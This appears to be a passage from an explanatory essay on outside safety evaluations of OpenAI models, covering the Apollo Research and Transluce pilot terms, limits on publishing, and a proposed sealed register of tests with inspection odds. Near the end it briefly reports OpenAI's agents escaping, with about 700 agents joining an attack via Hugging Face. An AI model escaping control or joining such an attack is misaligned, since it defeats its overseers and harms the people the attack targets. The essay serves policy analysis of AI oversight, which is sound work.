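| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Six people for four months, with agreed models and staff | Apollo Research, after possible redactions | Four claims under test, and any questions left unanswered |
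| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce, after possible redactions | What Transluce asked to see, and what OpenAI refused |

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. California's SB 53 already keeps the public from learning about internal use, so the pilot adds nothing to the public record on this subject. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but the published terms do not mention giving it to any regulator. If the report contained a serious warning about an internal model, officials and the public might not learn of it.

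OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. An employee's warning might therefore help them decide where to look without appearing in the report.

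The assessors did win the right to tell readers about such obstacles. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Without it, readers could not tell whether an assessor had found nothing or had been unable to look, just as Dye's investors could not tell bad news from no news. For example, if Transluce reports that it asked for ten sets of records and OpenAI refused three, customers can ask why.

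Employees may still be afraid to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Either way, employees who do not know what the rules forbid have a reason to tell evaluators less.

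Short visits can produce useful evidence. The researchers who established that about 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers described this limitation themselves.

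### A register with the dangerous details sealed

None of these arrangements gives the public a complete list of a company's tests. A register could do this without publishing methods of attack. The developer would enter each test before running it and later add one of a few fixed outcome categories. It would send the details to the regulator under seal. One entry for the invented company with the faulty cyberattack filter might look like this:

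| Test | Registered | Finished | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack filter, outside team 7 | 2 March | 9 March | Filter failed | Sealed until the company repairs the filter |

The register could also include a hash, a short code computed from the sealed file. If someone later altered the file, it would no longer match the code in the register, so an inspector could detect the change.

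The company ran ten tests, and its filter failed four. The register's value depends on how many tests the company enters and how many results it files.

| What the company does | What people learn from the register |
|---|---|
| Registers ten tests, files ten results and advertises the six passes | The bank sees the four failures |
| Registers ten tests but files only the six passes | Officials see that four results are missing, and can demand them |
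| Registers only the six passes and files those results | Nobody learns anything new |

When the public record is selective, the register would let the bank compare the company's four failures in ten with the rival's one in ten. The bank would not learn that long conversations caused the failures, but it could choose the safer product without knowing this. When the regulator is uninformed, the register helps only if the company enters each test before it knows the result. Even then, a dishonest company could run each test in secret first and register only the ones it expected to pass.

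Inspectors could make secret rehearsals riskier by checking the company's computer logs. If each day has a 20 percent chance of inspection and the four hidden tests took place on different days, inspectors would have about a 59 percent chance of catching at least one, compared with 20 percent if there were only one test. They would need access to the raw logs, and the company could not be allowed to choose the inspection days.

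A company could also lower its reported failure rate by adding easy tests. Another 30 tests that the filter was certain to pass would cut the rate from 40 percent to 10 percent without improving the filter. Some Massachusetts water suppliers used extra samples in much the same way. To prevent this, an independent body could choose a core set of tests for every developer and report those results separately. It would have to change the questions regularly so that developers could not train their models on them.

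Vague categories would also let the company record all four failures as "inconclusive". To prevent this, the rules could count any test without a clear pass as a failure unless an outside examiner agreed otherwise. Even then, readers could not tell whether a filter had let through one harmless detail or complete instructions for an attack, so the register would need at least a rough scale of severity.

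A register also lists only the tests that someone decided to run. OpenAI apparently learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped, and an entry reading "test completed" would not have revealed the attack. Developers would need to correct entries when they learned of such events, and report incidents that happened outside any test. Like the public list in the threshold calculation, a register could discourage testing unless the law required a minimum amount.
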